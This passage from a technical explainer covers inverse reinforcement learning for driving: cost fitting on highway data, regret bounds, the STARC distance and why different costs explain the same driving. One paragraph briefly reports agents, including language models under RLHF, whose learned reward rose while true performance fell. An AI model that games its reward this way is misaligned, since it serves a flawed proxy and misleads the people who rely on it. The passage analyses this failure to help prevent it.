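The weights now depend on what is in the list. In the three-manoeuvre example, the fitted weights were 1.03 on discomfort and 1.14 on closeness. Suppose the generator produces two almost identical versions of hard braking, which 10 per cent of drivers chose. Each version should then have a probability of only 5 per cent, which changes the fitted weights to 1.31 and 1.28. The drivers' inferred dislike of discomfort rises by more than a quarter, even though their behaviour is the same.

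*Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) corrects for this by dividing the feature space into bins and resampling until each bin holds about the same number of candidates. On roundabout drives without interaction, this reduced the average distance between predicted and real positions from 0.26 to 0.21 metres. In merging traffic, the distance rose from 0.067 to 0.072 metres, although the real trajectories became more probable under the model.

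### Training the sampler together with the cost

Guided cost learning, which Finn, Levine and Abbeel introduced in *Guided Cost Learning* (2016), corrects for uneven sampling by a formula. A policy generates M trajectories τⱼ with known probabilities q(τⱼ), and the estimate of Z divides each term by the probability of drawing it:

Z ≈ (1/M) Σⱼ exp(−C(τⱼ)) / q(τⱼ).

A trajectory that the policy produces twice as often counts half as much each time, so duplicates no longer distort the result. The estimate is still unreliable if the policy rarely produces the low-cost trajectories that make up most of Z, so the algorithm keeps improving the policy as the cost changes.

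Adversarial IRL adds a classifier trained to distinguish the human's behaviour from the policy's. The cost is part of the classifier, so training the classifier also trains the cost, while the policy learns to produce behaviour that the classifier classifies as human. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) reports that, in tests that did not involve traffic, the learned rewards still worked when the environment's dynamics changed, and the method greatly outperformed earlier ones under those changes.

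Guided cost learning and adversarial IRL remain standard comparisons. In *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ghanem, Howell and colleagues (2025) tested them against a new method that updates the cost after every demonstration, giving each algorithm a single expert trajectory in several simulated control tasks. Averaged over training, guided cost learning achieved 92 per cent of the expert's reward at balancing a pole on a cart, adversarial IRL 95 per cent and the new method 99 per cent. At driving an underpowered car up a hill, the figures were about 25, 23 and 68 per cent. The new method minimises the average cost of the demonstrations minus that of the samples, which is, up to a constant, an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood.

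### From a highway recording to a fitted cost

Huang and colleagues apply the sampling approach to 15 minutes of morning traffic on US Highway 101, from the Next Generation Simulation dataset. The data cover 640 metres of road with five main lanes and give the positions of nearly 3,000 vehicles ten times a second. Small errors in position become large errors in acceleration and jerk, so the researchers first smooth the tracks with a filter that fits cubic polynomials to two-second windows. They then take 50 overlapping five-second stretches from each driver's track, which lasts 50 to 70 seconds.

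For each stretch, the method combines 11 target speeds, from 5 m/s below the current speed to 5 m/s above it, with up to three target lanes. Polynomials in time describe a smooth trajectory from the car's current state to each target, which gives about 30 candidates. The candidates would not include either braking manoeuvre from the opening example, because both slow the car by 8 m/s.

Real driving is too uneven to resemble such smooth curves, so Huang and colleagues also replace each demonstration with a polynomial that has the same start and end. The learned weight on jerk therefore reflects this smoothed driving, which may be gentler than what the passengers felt.

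A simulation plays out every candidate among the surrounding cars, and yields eight features at each time step:

| Concern | Features |
|---|---|
| Progress | Speed |
| Comfort | Size of the forward acceleration, sideways acceleration and forward jerk |
| Risk | e^(−h) for the car in front and for the car behind, where h is the time gap in seconds; whether there is a collision |
| Effect on others | Total braking by the cars that the manoeuvre affects |

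A one-second gap to the car in front gives a risk of 0.37, and a three-second gap gives 0.05. Huang and colleagues sum each feature over the trajectory and divide by its largest value in the dataset, so that features in different units, such as metres per second and metres per second squared, can be compared. The weights therefore apply to fractions of the observed maximum, and can't be used on another dataset without the same scaling.

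The researchers fixed the cost weight on collisions at 10 because this gave more accurate predictions than fitting it. Recordings without crashes show that drivers avoid crashing, but don't put an upper limit on how much drivers dislike it. The researchers therefore chose the weight that matters most for safety themselves and fitted only the other seven to the recorded driving.

The fit maximises

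J(w) = Σᵢ [ −w · f(τᵢ) − ln Σⱼ exp(−w · f(τᵢⱼ)) ] − λ‖w‖²,

where τᵢ is a demonstration and τᵢⱼ are its candidates. The last term penalises large weights, and Huang and colleagues set λ to 0.01 after comparing three values. The simulation has to run only once, because changing the weights doesn't change the features. Fitting one driver's cost to 35 stretches took about 18 minutes on a desktop processor.

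The weights can be read as a description of the driver. One driver's cost function weighted speed more heavily than comfort and assigned a probability of nearly 75 per cent to overtaking on the right, which the driver did. Another driver's cost function weighted comfort most heavily and assigned a probability of 88 per cent to staying in the lane.

To test the costs, Huang and colleagues took the three most probable candidates in each of the driver's 15 remaining stretches and measured how far the closest one ended from the driver's real position. Over 100 drivers, the average error was 2.07 metres with a personal cost for each driver and 2.68 metres with one shared cost. It was 4.50 metres with a standard pair of hand-written rules for following the car ahead and changing lanes, and 4.99 metres assuming constant velocity. These last two methods were scored on a single prediction rather than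 the closest of three, which explains part of their larger error.

Overlap between the training and test data also skews the comparison between personal and shared cost functions. A minute of driving contains only 12 separate five-second stretches, so the 50 must overlap, each starting about a second after the last. With a random split, nearly every test stretch shares most of its driving with a training stretch. This favours the personal cost functions over the shared one, which Huang and colleagues fitted to 150 stretches from 20 vehicles. Drivers probably differ, and treating them as identical is an error in the model of the driver, but the 0.6 metres may overstate how much a personal cost function helps on a new journey.

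### How the approximations compare

Wu and colleagues compared four approximations on recordings from roundabouts. They trained on 80 of 113 trajectories of cars driving freely and 150 of 233 pairs of interacting cars. They then tested each cost function on the same roundabout and on merging roads with a different layout, measuring error as the average distance from the real trajectory.

| Method | Free driving: familiar / new road (m) | Interacting: familiar / new road (m) | Training time: free / interacting (min) |
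|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled candidates | 0.21 / 0.74 | 0.066 / 0.072 | 6 / 5 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.23 / 0.90 | 0.14 / 0.16 | 60 / 90 |
| Single optimal trajectory | 0.29 / 0.89 | 0.14 / 0.17 | 1,800 / 1,260 |
| Guided cost learning | 3.73 / 46.70 | 1.53 / 4.69 | 40 / 30 |

The clearest result is that sampling is faster. It generates its candidates once, in about a minute, whereas Kuderer's method solves an optimisation problem for every demonstration each time the weights change. Sampling was only slightly more accurate than the Laplace approximation for free driving on a familiar road, but about twice as accurate for interactions between cars, where yielding and going first are distinct options. Wu and colleagues also found the Laplace method sensitive to noise and to the choice of features.

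Guided cost learning had to learn its own features from at most 150 examples, while the other three methods used four or six hand-chosen features. Its poor result therefore doesn't show that its estimate of Z is worse. Wu and colleagues suggest that the training sets were too small.

In the interacting scenes, forward acceleration has a fitted weight of 1, while the two features for distance to the other car have weights of 0.007 and 0.022. The sampler discards every path that would hit something, so the cost only has to rank the collision-free paths that remain. The small distance weights therefore don't show that drivers hardly care about near misses. Using these weights with a generator that lacks this check would remove most of the protection against crashes.

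### Costs computed by neural networks

In the studies above, someone has to choose the features. In *Watch This* (2016), Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner instead trained a neural network to turn sensor readings directly into a map of costs, using more than 25,000 samples from 13 drivers and over 120 kilometres of driving. According to *Inverse reinforcement learning for autonomous navigation via differentiable semantic mapping and planning* (2021), the network's original inputs were the mean and variance of the height of the laser points in each grid cell, and whether the cell was visible. The network outputs a cost for each cell, and a backward pass over the grid finds the probable paths.

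The learned cost predicted human paths better than a hand-made one, and it could compensate for a sensor miscalibration that made the hand-made cost unusable. Wulfmeier and his co-authors left moving obstacles to future work. Z can be computed on the grid because a wall stays in the same cell. But if another car occupies a cell now and leaves in two seconds, that cell needs a different cost at each moment, which makes the problem much larger.

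*GoIRL* (2025) still uses a grid, but to predict where road users will go. A network encodes the driving context and assigns a reward to each cell. The backward pass is the same as in the taxi study, but written in logarithms. A second network turns the sampled grid paths into smooth trajectories.

A linear cost can be as accurate as a more flexible one. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* compared a linear cost with a neural network that scored the same candidate trajectories, using about 10,500 training examples from city driving. The linear cost's top three candidates included the one closest to the real trajectory 69.9 per cent of the time, compared with 68.6 per cent for the network. With this amount of data, replacing the linear cost with a network meant losing readable weights without improving accuracy.

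### What the other cars do during the fit

The features of a candidate trajectory depend on how other road users would have responded to it, but the recording shows only how they responded to what the driver did.

Suppose a driver stays in lane although cutting in front of another car would have saved time worth 1 unit of cost. If the simulation replays the other car's recorded path, cutting in causes a collision, which has a fixed cost of 10. The model then gives staying in lane a probability of 99.99 per cent whatever the weight on making others brake, so the scene provides almost no evidence about that weight. If the simulated car brakes instead, it avoids the collision. With no weight on making others brake, the model then gives staying in lane a probability of only 27 per cent, so fitting the model to the driver's choice raises that weight.

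Huang and colleagues therefore replay each car's recorded path until that car comes too close behind the simulated driver, or behind another car that has already had to react. The intelligent driver model, a standard formula for following the car in front, then controls the car, which can brake or accelerate but can't change lanes. The table gives the test errors for this arrangement and some variants.

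| Treatment of other cars | Personal cost (m) | Shared cost (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Replay with reactions | 2.07 | 2.68 |
| Replay with reactions, but no feature for making others brake | 2.20 | 3.41 |
| Replay without reactions | 2.15 | 3.17 |
| Fitted with replay and reactions, tested with forecasts | 2.32 | 2.72 |
| Fitted with forecasts | 2.35 | 3.16 |

Replay without reactions fit the training data more closely than replay with reactions, but had larger errors in the test. Choosing an environment model by its fit to the training data would therefore have led to the worse one. The fourth row is closest to what a planner can achieve, because a real car doesn't know other drivers' future paths. Using forecasts increased the error of the personal costs by 0.25 metres and hardly affected the shared cost, which reduced the advantage of personal costs to 0.4 metres.

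*Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning*, by the same group with Haochen Liu, replaces the rules with a network that makes a separate prediction of the surrounding traffic for each of 10 to 30 candidates. At a junction, for example, the network predicts that the other car will go first if the planning car yields and will wait if it doesn't. Conditioning on the plan cut prediction errors by about 10 per cent. It also brought the plans closer to the recorded driving, about as close as when the planner was given the surrounding traffic's real future paths.

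The network learned from recordings that show only one plan per scene, so its predictions for the other candidates are based on different scenes. When a candidate was unlike normal driving, the network sometimes predicted that other cars would fail to react and crash into it. The planner then rejects the candidate, which is often right, but the fit counts the artificial crash as a reason for the driver's choice. The demonstrations are the tracks of the self-driving cars that collected the data. The study chose these tracks because they contain no aggressive or unsafe behaviour, but it doesn't establish how much of the driving was human.

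### The same likelihood in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have changed the features, the grouping of drivers and the use of the cost more than the fitting method. *HAD-Gen* (Wang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) uses the same likelihood over polynomial candidates to create simulated traffic for testing self-driving cars. It groups vehicles on a highway by how much time each spends close to the car in front or closing in on it, which gives 7,776 normal, 2,297 cautious and 7 aggressive vehicles, and then fits a cost to each group.

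Some of the weights are implausible. Speed has a positive cost in all three groups, highest for the aggressive drivers. Sideways acceleration has a negative cost in all three, which implies that even cautious drivers prefer it. Wang and colleagues interpret the large value for aggressive drivers as a tendency to change lanes abruptly. Another possible cause is that real cars weave slightly and the polynomial candidates don't, in which case the fit would reward weaving in every group. With only seven vehicles, the aggressive group's weights would be uncertain in any case.

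How other cars are treated matters again when a policy learns to drive under the fitted cost. With replayed traffic that reacted by rule, 64 per cent of cars using the normal policy reached the end of the road and 23 per cent left the carriageway. When all the cars learned together, 91 per cent reached the end and 2 per cent left the carriageway, although 7 per cent still collided.

Morales and Ferreri (2026), in *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers*, fit the same regularised likelihood for powered chairs that travel in pairs so that their passengers can talk. Their data are 409 minutes of indoor driving by ten pairs of people. The candidates come from the planner that will later use the cost. During the fit, they use the partner's recorded path instead of a prediction, so that prediction errors don't affect the weights. Huang and colleagues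 instead simulate responses to the candidates, which a recorded path can't provide, but the simulated responses may be wrong.

Their test is stricter than the one on Highway 101. They refit the cost ten times, each time leaving out one pair and scoring the cost on that pair's choices. On average, the driver's actual choice ranked above about 90 per cent of the candidates. A random pick from the candidates would match the driver's choice with a probability of about 0.8 per cent. Equal weights on the scaled features raise the typical probability of that choice to 2.3 per cent, and fitted weights raise it to 3.5 per cent. Measured by log-likelihood, about two thirds of the improvement over chance came from choosing and scaling the features, and the rest came from fitting the weights.

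Morales and Ferreri changed several of the fitted weights because the fit ranks candidates one instant at a time and can't detect problems that build up over a run, such as the two chairs repeatedly swapping sides or one of them spinning on the spot. They also added braking and clearance rules that the cost can't override.

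## How does an error in the cost become worse driving?

A fitted cost always contains some error, but many errors don't change what the planner does. In the three-manoeuvre example, the planner would still brake gently if the weight on closeness were half its fitted value, or double. The usual measure of the harm is regret, which is the true cost of the behaviour the planner chooses minus the true cost of the best behaviour available. Regret is zero if the planner still chooses the best behaviour, even when its fitted cost is wrong.

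### The basic bound

Let J(π) be the expected total cost of policy π under the true cost function, and Ĵ(π) its expected total under the learned one. Suppose the learned cost of a single step is wrong by at most e, in every state and for every action. Over a whole trajectory, the errors add up to at most e + γe + γ²e + … = e/(1 − γ), so J and Ĵ differ by at most that much for any policy. If π* is the best policy under the true cost and π̂ the best under the learned cost, then

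J(π̂) ≤ Ĵ(π̂) + e/(1 − γ) ≤ Ĵ(π*) + e/(1 − γ) ≤ J(π*) + 2e/(1 − γ).

The middle step holds because no policy has a lower learned cost than π̂. Each of the other two steps adds at most e/(1 − γ), so the regret is at most 2e/(1 − γ). With e = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 2. If each time step costs between 0 and 1, total costs can reach 100, so the bound is 2 per cent of the range.

The bound can't be tightened without further assumptions. If the learned cost is too low by e at every step of one manoeuvre and too high by e at every step of another, the planner may choose the first even though its true cost is almost 2e per step higher.

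The derivation assumes that the planner finds the policy with the lowest learned cost, predicts the results of its actions correctly, and discounts the future as the true cost does. If its search misses the minimum, the shortfall adds to the regret. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version for a planner whose discount factor γ̂ differs from the true value γ₀. The mismatch adds at most |γ₀ − γ̂| / ((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ̂)) times the largest reward per step. With γ₀ = 0.99 and γ̂ = 0.98, this is 50 times the largest reward per step, or half of the largest possible total reward.

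The hardest condition to meet is keeping the error below e in every state. The coarse grid for two cars had 25.6 billion states. At ten recorded moments a second, recording each state once would take 81 years of driving. Good drivers also avoid many of these states, so more recordings of good driving would not cover them.

### Closing in, and colliding

This example treats the fitted weights, 1.03 on discomfort and 1.14 on closeness, as the driver's true weights. In a new scene, the planner can slow down, with discomfort 2 and closeness 0.5, or close in on the car ahead, with discomfort 0.5 and closeness 2. The true cost is 2.63 for slowing down and 2.80 for closing in.

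If the learned weight on closeness is 15 per cent too low, at 0.97, the learned costs are 2.54 for slowing down and 2.45 for closing in, so the planner closes in, with a regret of about 0.17. In this scene the choice depends only on which weight is larger, and it changes once the closeness weight is about 10 per cent too low. An error of 5 per cent therefore causes no regret. A closeness weight of zero causes the same regret as one that is 15 per cent too low, because the planner makes the same choice.

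The loss is small because a small error in the weights can reverse a choice only between options with nearly equal true costs.

Suppose the true cost also includes a collision feature, which is 1 if the car hits something and 0 otherwise, with a weight of 50. Suppose too that no manoeuvre in the training data, whether driven or only possible, led to a collision. The feature is then always 0, so the model's expected value for it matches the demonstrated value whatever the weight. The data therefore contribute zero gradient for that weight, and a penalty on large weights sets it to 0.

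In the next scene, continuing has features (0, 3, 1) and ends in a collision, while stopping hard has features (4, 0, 0). The learned costs are 3.42 for continuing and 4.12 for stopping, so the planner continues. The true cost of continuing is 53.42, and the planner's regret is about 49.

This regret depends on whether the error in the weight changes the planner's choice and how much worse the new choice is under the true cost, rather than on the size of the error itself. If the learned collision weight were 1, it would still be wrong by 49, but continuing would then cost 4.42 and the planner would correctly stop. Any collision weight above 0.70 gives the same choice here.

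The collision weight must be more accurate when a collision is possible than when it is certain. If continuing leads to a collision with probability p, its true cost is 3.42 + 50p, and stopping is better once p exceeds 1.4 per cent. A planner with a collision weight of 10 would continue until the risk reached 7 per cent, and one with a weight of 1 would continue until it reached 70 per cent. Just below those limits, their regrets are 2.8 and 34. A rough weight set by hand can therefore be enough to prevent crashes that would otherwise be certain, but still let the planner take too much risk.

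More data of the same kind would not reveal the missing collision weight. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) describes the same limit when people label recorded situations with rewards. If the recordings leave out a feature direction that the optimal policy uses, no way of choosing labels can recover it. In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested whether such gaps matter separately from the amount of data. They deleted observations from the simulated agents that contributed most to one direction of the data, and the same number from a control group without targeting that direction. The additional error in situations an agent had not visited was concentrated in the targeted direction.

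### Why planners find the errors

Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound that shows which errors count. For a fixed number of steps, and written in costs, it is

J(π̂) − J(π*) ≤ Σ [n(π̂; s, a) − n(π*; s, a)] × [c(s, a) − ĉ(s, a)],

where c is the true cost, ĉ is the learned cost, and n(π; s, a) is the expected number of times that policy π takes action a in state s. The sum runs over all states and actions. An error drops out wherever the planner and the best policy do the same thing equally often. In the collision scene, the planner collides once, the best policy never does, and the learned cost of the collision is 50 too low, so the bound is 50 and the regret is 49. In the closing-in scene, the bound is 0.26 and the regret is 0.17. As Lindner and colleagues note, an error in a state that is difficult to reach has little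 effect on performance.

The direction of the error matters too. The planner favors states whose learned cost is too low and avoids those whose cost is too high, but avoiding a state does harm only if the best policy would have visited it. Suppose a planner scores 100 equally good candidate plans, and the errors in their learned costs are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2. The cost of the plan it chooses will be too low by 0.5 on average, compared with 0.3 if it scores only ten. The more plans the planner scores, the more likely it is to find one whose cost is badly understated.

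Errors in the cost do no harm if the candidate manoeuvres are equally good. But the largest errors will often be in the costs of bad manoeuvres, because the recordings contain few of them.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes a severe failure of this kind in Atari video games. After fitting a reward function, the researchers froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The agent's score under the learned reward kept rising while its real game score fell sharply. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes similar failures in language models to distribution shift, in which training moves the model's outputs away from those used to fit the reward. If the reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, the parameters that fit the old outputs best are no longer the best for the new ones, and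 even unlimited data of the original kind may not lead to the best policy.

A driving planner that chooses among 50 to 150 smooth candidate trajectories has much less freedom than an agent trained for millions of steps. An error in the cost can affect its choice only if the generator offers a trajectory that the cost scores wrongly. Replacing the generator with a more flexible search may therefore increase the regret even if the cost stays the same.

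### Low error on test data

Checking the learned cost on held-out data doesn't rule out these failures. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that a test set can only establish accuracy on the distribution it comes from, and that optimising the learned reward changes that distribution. Suppose a test set has 10,000 trajectories, one of which ends in a collision, and the learned cost is correct except that it gives collisions a weight of 0 instead of 50. The average error is only 50/10,000, or 0.005, but the planner has a regret of 49 whenever it encounters the collision scene.

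A bound on regret can use the average error instead of the largest one if it also accounts for coverage. Let ε be the average absolute per-step error on the data. Let κ be the largest ratio, over all situations, of the share of time the planner or the best policy spends in a situation to that situation's share of the data. The regret is then at most 2κε/(1 − γ). If the planner spends 1 per cent of its time in a situation that makes up one in 100,000 moments of the data, κ is at least 1,000. If the data omit the situation, κ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. Recordings of good drivers should cover the best policy's situations fairly well, so the main danger is that the planner spends time in situations the data rarely or never include.

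*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) gives a small example of a learned reward that closely matched the true one on transitions from its training environment but computed something different. In a modified environment, it would have led the agent to an object that destroys the goal, earning a true return of zero.

Tran and colleagues measured the loss of return in a simulated recommender system with known rewards. They changed what the system offered so that simulated users had to enter situations the recorded behaviour rarely covered. Two existing IRL methods, IQ-Learn and GenPQR, lost about 17 percentage points of return for every additional 10 per cent of time the new policy spent outside the data. Their own method, which pools demonstrations from many agents with different rewards, showed no clear decline.

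They also had a simulated highway but did not run this test on it, because ordinary driving there already exposed the features that mattered, and plausible changes to the dynamics didn't push the cars far enough outside the data for a clean test. This is mildly encouraging for routine motorway driving, but it gives no information about near-collisions, which ordinary driving seldom includes.

### From too few demonstrations to lost value

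A small dataset leads to errors even when it covers the right situations. In the three-manoeuvre example, the true weights on closeness and discomfort differ by 0.11. After 100 recorded choices, the difference between the fitted weights also has a standard deviation of about 0.11, by the usual normal approximation. With about one in six such datasets, the planner would make the wrong choice in the closing-in scene, for an average regret of 0.03. With 1,000 choices, fewer than one dataset in 1,000 would lead to that error.

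When the cost has no fixed list of features, the error passes through an estimate of the driver's policy. Lindner and colleagues bound the error in the reward for action a in state s by

A × |error in the driver's probability of choosing a| + Σ V(s′) × |error in the probability that s′ comes next|.

Here A is how much worse the action is than the driver's own choice, and V(s′) is the value of the next state. Both can be as large as the highest reward per step times the number of steps left. The second term matters in traffic. Suppose a driver waits at a junction because an oncoming car probably won't yield. If the model overestimates the chance of yielding, the inferred reward must account for the wait in some other way, such as a dislike of turning. With 50 steps left and a reward of at most 1 per step, an error of two percentage points in the chance of yielding can change the inferred reward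 by as much as 2.

The theorem guarantees only that some reward compatible with the estimated policy lies this close to the true one, and an algorithm may pick a different compatible reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), which introduced GenPQR, similarly notes that a method can fit the policy well without recovering the reward. Its guarantees have separate terms for the error in the estimated policy and the error in the long-run values computed from that policy.

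Xu and colleagues follow the error through to the planner's performance. With N observed state-action pairs from a driver who always acts optimally, they bound the error in the reward, with probability at least 1 − δ, by

R / (1 − γ̂) × √( ln(|S||Π|/δ) / 2N ),

where R is the largest reward per step, |S| is the number of states, and |Π| is the number of different policies that could be optimal under the planner's discount factor γ̂. The basic bound then multiplies this by 2/(1 − γ̂) to give the loss in value. The horizon therefore counts twice, once in inferring the reward and once in planning with it. Raising γ̂ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the loss by at least 100, and four times as much data only halves it.

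A planner that looks less far ahead than the driver did may therefore do better when data are scarce, although the mismatch in discount factors adds an extra term to the bound. The bound is too loose to determine how far ahead the planner should look. With a true discount factor of 0.99 and a planner that uses 0.9, the extra term alone is 90 out of a possible 100.

The experiments are better evidence. Xu and colleagues ran two IRL algorithms on four grid-world tasks with a true discount factor of 0.99. For every task and amount of data, the discount factor that best matched the expert was lower than the true one. Choosing it by cross-validation, with a fifth of the demonstrations held out, worked almost as well as choosing it with access to the expert's action in every state. None of the tasks involved other moving agents, so the best discount factor for traffic remains unknown.

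In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) calculate how quickly the error shrinks when they assume no particular form for the reward. They estimate the expert's policy by maximum likelihood, then reconstruct one particular reward that fits it. If d numbers describe the state and β measures how smoothly the expert's action values vary with it, the mean squared error falls in proportion to N^(−2β/(d + 2β)), apart from logarithmic factors. They also prove a lower bound with the same exponent, so no other estimator can do much better in general.

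When β = 1, which roughly means that the action values have a bounded slope, halving the typical error takes 64 times as much data if four numbers describe one car, and 1,024 times as much if eight numbers describe two cars. For a linear cost with a fixed list of features, it takes four times as much. This is a strong reason to choose features by hand when data are limited, provided that the list includes everything important.

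Consecutive moments of a recording also resemble each other, so they provide less information than the same number of independent samples. The guarantee accounts for this by dividing N by the time the expert's situation takes to become nearly independent of where it started. But it averages the error over the situations the expert visits, so it doesn't limit the error in other situations that a planner with a wrong cost might reach.

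### Measuring the error in a cost

Xu and colleagues scored each learned policy by counting the states in which it chose a different action from the expert. Arora and Doshi warn that this count can mislead, because a difference in one state may be crucial to the task. A planner that chooses the same action as good drivers in 9,999 out of 10,000 situations, but hits another car in the remaining one, would get a nearly perfect score.

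Comparing the weights or rewards directly is no better. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that two rewards can be arbitrarily far apart and rank all policies identically, or arbitrarily close and rank them in opposite orders. For example, multiplying a reward by a million moves it far from the original without changing the ranking. Dividing it by a million makes it nearly equal to its own negative, which ranks policies in reverse.

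Inverse learning error measures the consequences instead. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) credits it to Choi and Kim in 2011. It is the difference in value, under the true reward, between the policy that is optimal for the true reward and the policy that is optimal for the learned one. This is the regret from each starting state, combined into one number. It is zero if the two policies differ but are equally good.

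Inverse learning error depends on which situations are tested. When the closeness weight is 15 per cent too low, the error is zero in the original three-manoeuvre scene and 0.17 in the closing-in scene. Computing the error also requires solving the planning problem again for every learned cost, and a poor result may come from the planner rather than the cost.

The STARC distance of Skalse and colleagues compares the reward functions themselves, after removing the differences that don't matter. The first step removes terms that cancel along every path, and differences in how a reward is divided among possible next states when its average stays the same. The second divides what is left by its size, so that scale has no effect. If s(R) is the standardised reward, the distance in the version that Skalse and Abate use is

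d(R₁, R₂) = ½ ‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖.

It ranges from 0 to 1, and is 0 only when the two rewards rank all policies the same way. The table applies the measures to an environment with the closing-in scene and the collision scene. Standardising a cost here means subtracting the average cost of the two options in each scene and then rescaling.

| Learned weights | Distance from true weights | Regret, closing-in scene | Regret, collision scene | STARC distance |
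|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights doubled | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Closeness 15% too low | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.003 |
| Collision weight 1, not 50 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Collision weight 0, not 50 | 50 | 0 | 49 | 0.99 |

The distance between the weights is almost useless here because it is about the same for a harmless change of scale as for an error that makes the planner drive into things. The STARC distance differs between these two cases. It is tiny for the closeness error because 0.17 is very small compared with the cost of a collision.

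A collision weight of 1 produces the right choice in both scenes, but its STARC distance is 0.25 because the measure covers all policies, including poor ones. For example, one policy might close in but always stop for the obstacle, while another slows down but hits it a tenth of the time. The first has a much lower true cost, but with a collision weight of 1, the second has a lower learned cost. A planner with a short list of candidates may face this kind of choice.

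Skalse and colleagues prove that if the learned reward ranks one policy at least as high as another, switching to the higher-ranked policy loses at most a constant times the STARC distance. This loss, the regret, is measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. They also prove that some pair of policies always has a regret of at least another constant times the distance. The worst-case regret is therefore low if and only if the distance is small. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC distance correlated with regret at 0.86, compared with 0.78 for an earlier measure called EPIC.

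The theorems assume a finite number of states, and estimates for continuous movement are less reliable. In a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance between a reward and an equivalent version of it at 0.90, although the true distance is 0. The estimate for the opposite reward was 1.71, on a scale without the factor of one half. The estimates put five reward functions in the expected order, but the numbers themselves meant little.

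Inverse learning error and the STARC distance both require the true reward, so researchers can compute them in simulation but not for a cost fitted to real drivers. A small STARC distance also applies only to the dynamics and discount factor used to calculate it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of assumptions about how people act on their rewards, a reward learned under one set of dynamics may have the wrong optimal policies under another. It proves a similar result for changes in the discount factor, even small ones. A cost that ranks every policy correctly on dry roads may therefore rank them wrongly on ice.

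## Why can different cost functions explain the same driving?

A cost function that is zero everywhere fits any recording, however much data there is. This is the degenerate solution that concerned Ng and Russell, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) add in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that any constant cost has the same effect. The maximum-entropy model rules out these costs, but many others would still fit even if the recordings gave the exact probability of every action in every situation. A cost function is identifiable from a given kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would determine it, and recordings of one kind of car on one kind of road are usually not enough.

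### What recordings leave open

If drivers always take the lowest-cost option, doubling every cost doesn't change their driving, so the scale of the cost function can't be inferred from it. The maximum-entropy model does set a scale, but only as a measure of how consistently drivers choose low-cost options. Two groups with the same preferences therefore get different weights if one is more consistent.

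The data cannot determine a feature's weight if the feature was the same for every option. This was the problem with the collision weight. Rain is another example, because it falls on the car whether the car brakes or not, so it adds the same cost to every manoeuvre and cancels out of every comparison. If two features always change in proportion, such as distance lost and time lost at a steady speed, the data determine only their combined effect.

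Two cost functions can also explain the same driving if they assign different costs to individual outcomes but have the same average cost. Suppose that when a driver pulls out at a junction, the oncoming car yields nine times in ten. A cost of 0 when it yields and 10 when it doesn't averages 1, as does a cost of 1 in both cases, so a driver who minimises expected cost behaves the same under either. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call this kind of change S′-redistribution, where S′ stands for the next state. In a town where oncoming drivers yield only half the time, the averages would be 5 and 1, so the two cost functions could lead to different driving.

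The last kind of ambiguity is potential shaping, which Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell introduced in 1999 in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. It starts from any function Φ that gives each state a number, the potential, and changes the cost of a step from s to s′ to

c′(s, a, s′) = c(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

For example, suppose a car is either well back from the car in front or close to it, and at each step the driver can keep that position or switch to the other. The proximity cost in the table adds 1 for every step that starts close to the other car, and another 2 for the braking needed to drop back. The manoeuvre cost comes from shaping the proximity cost with γ = 0.9 and a potential of 10 for being close and 0 for being well back.

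| Choice | Proximity cost | Manoeuvre cost |
|---|---|---|
| Well back, stay there | 0 | 0 |
| Well back, close in | 0 | 9 |
| Close, stay there | 1 | 0 |
| Close, drop back | 3 | −7 |

These two costs produce identical driving, although they look like the costs of different people. One person dislikes being close to other cars. The other doesn't mind being close, but dislikes getting closer and enjoys dropping back.

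### Why shaping terms cancel

Over a trajectory that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the added terms sum to

Σₜ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Each step adds γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁), and the next step subtracts the same amount, so only the first and last terms remain. If Φ is bounded, the last term shrinks to zero as the trajectory gets longer. The total cost of every trajectory from s₀ therefore changes by −Φ(s₀), and the ranking of these trajectories stays the same.

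In the example, staying close forever has a total cost of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 under the proximity cost and 0 under the manoeuvre cost. Dropping back and staying there has a total cost of 3 under the proximity cost and −7 under the manoeuvre cost. Switching from the proximity cost to the manoeuvre cost lowers both totals by 10, so dropping back is better by 7 under either cost.

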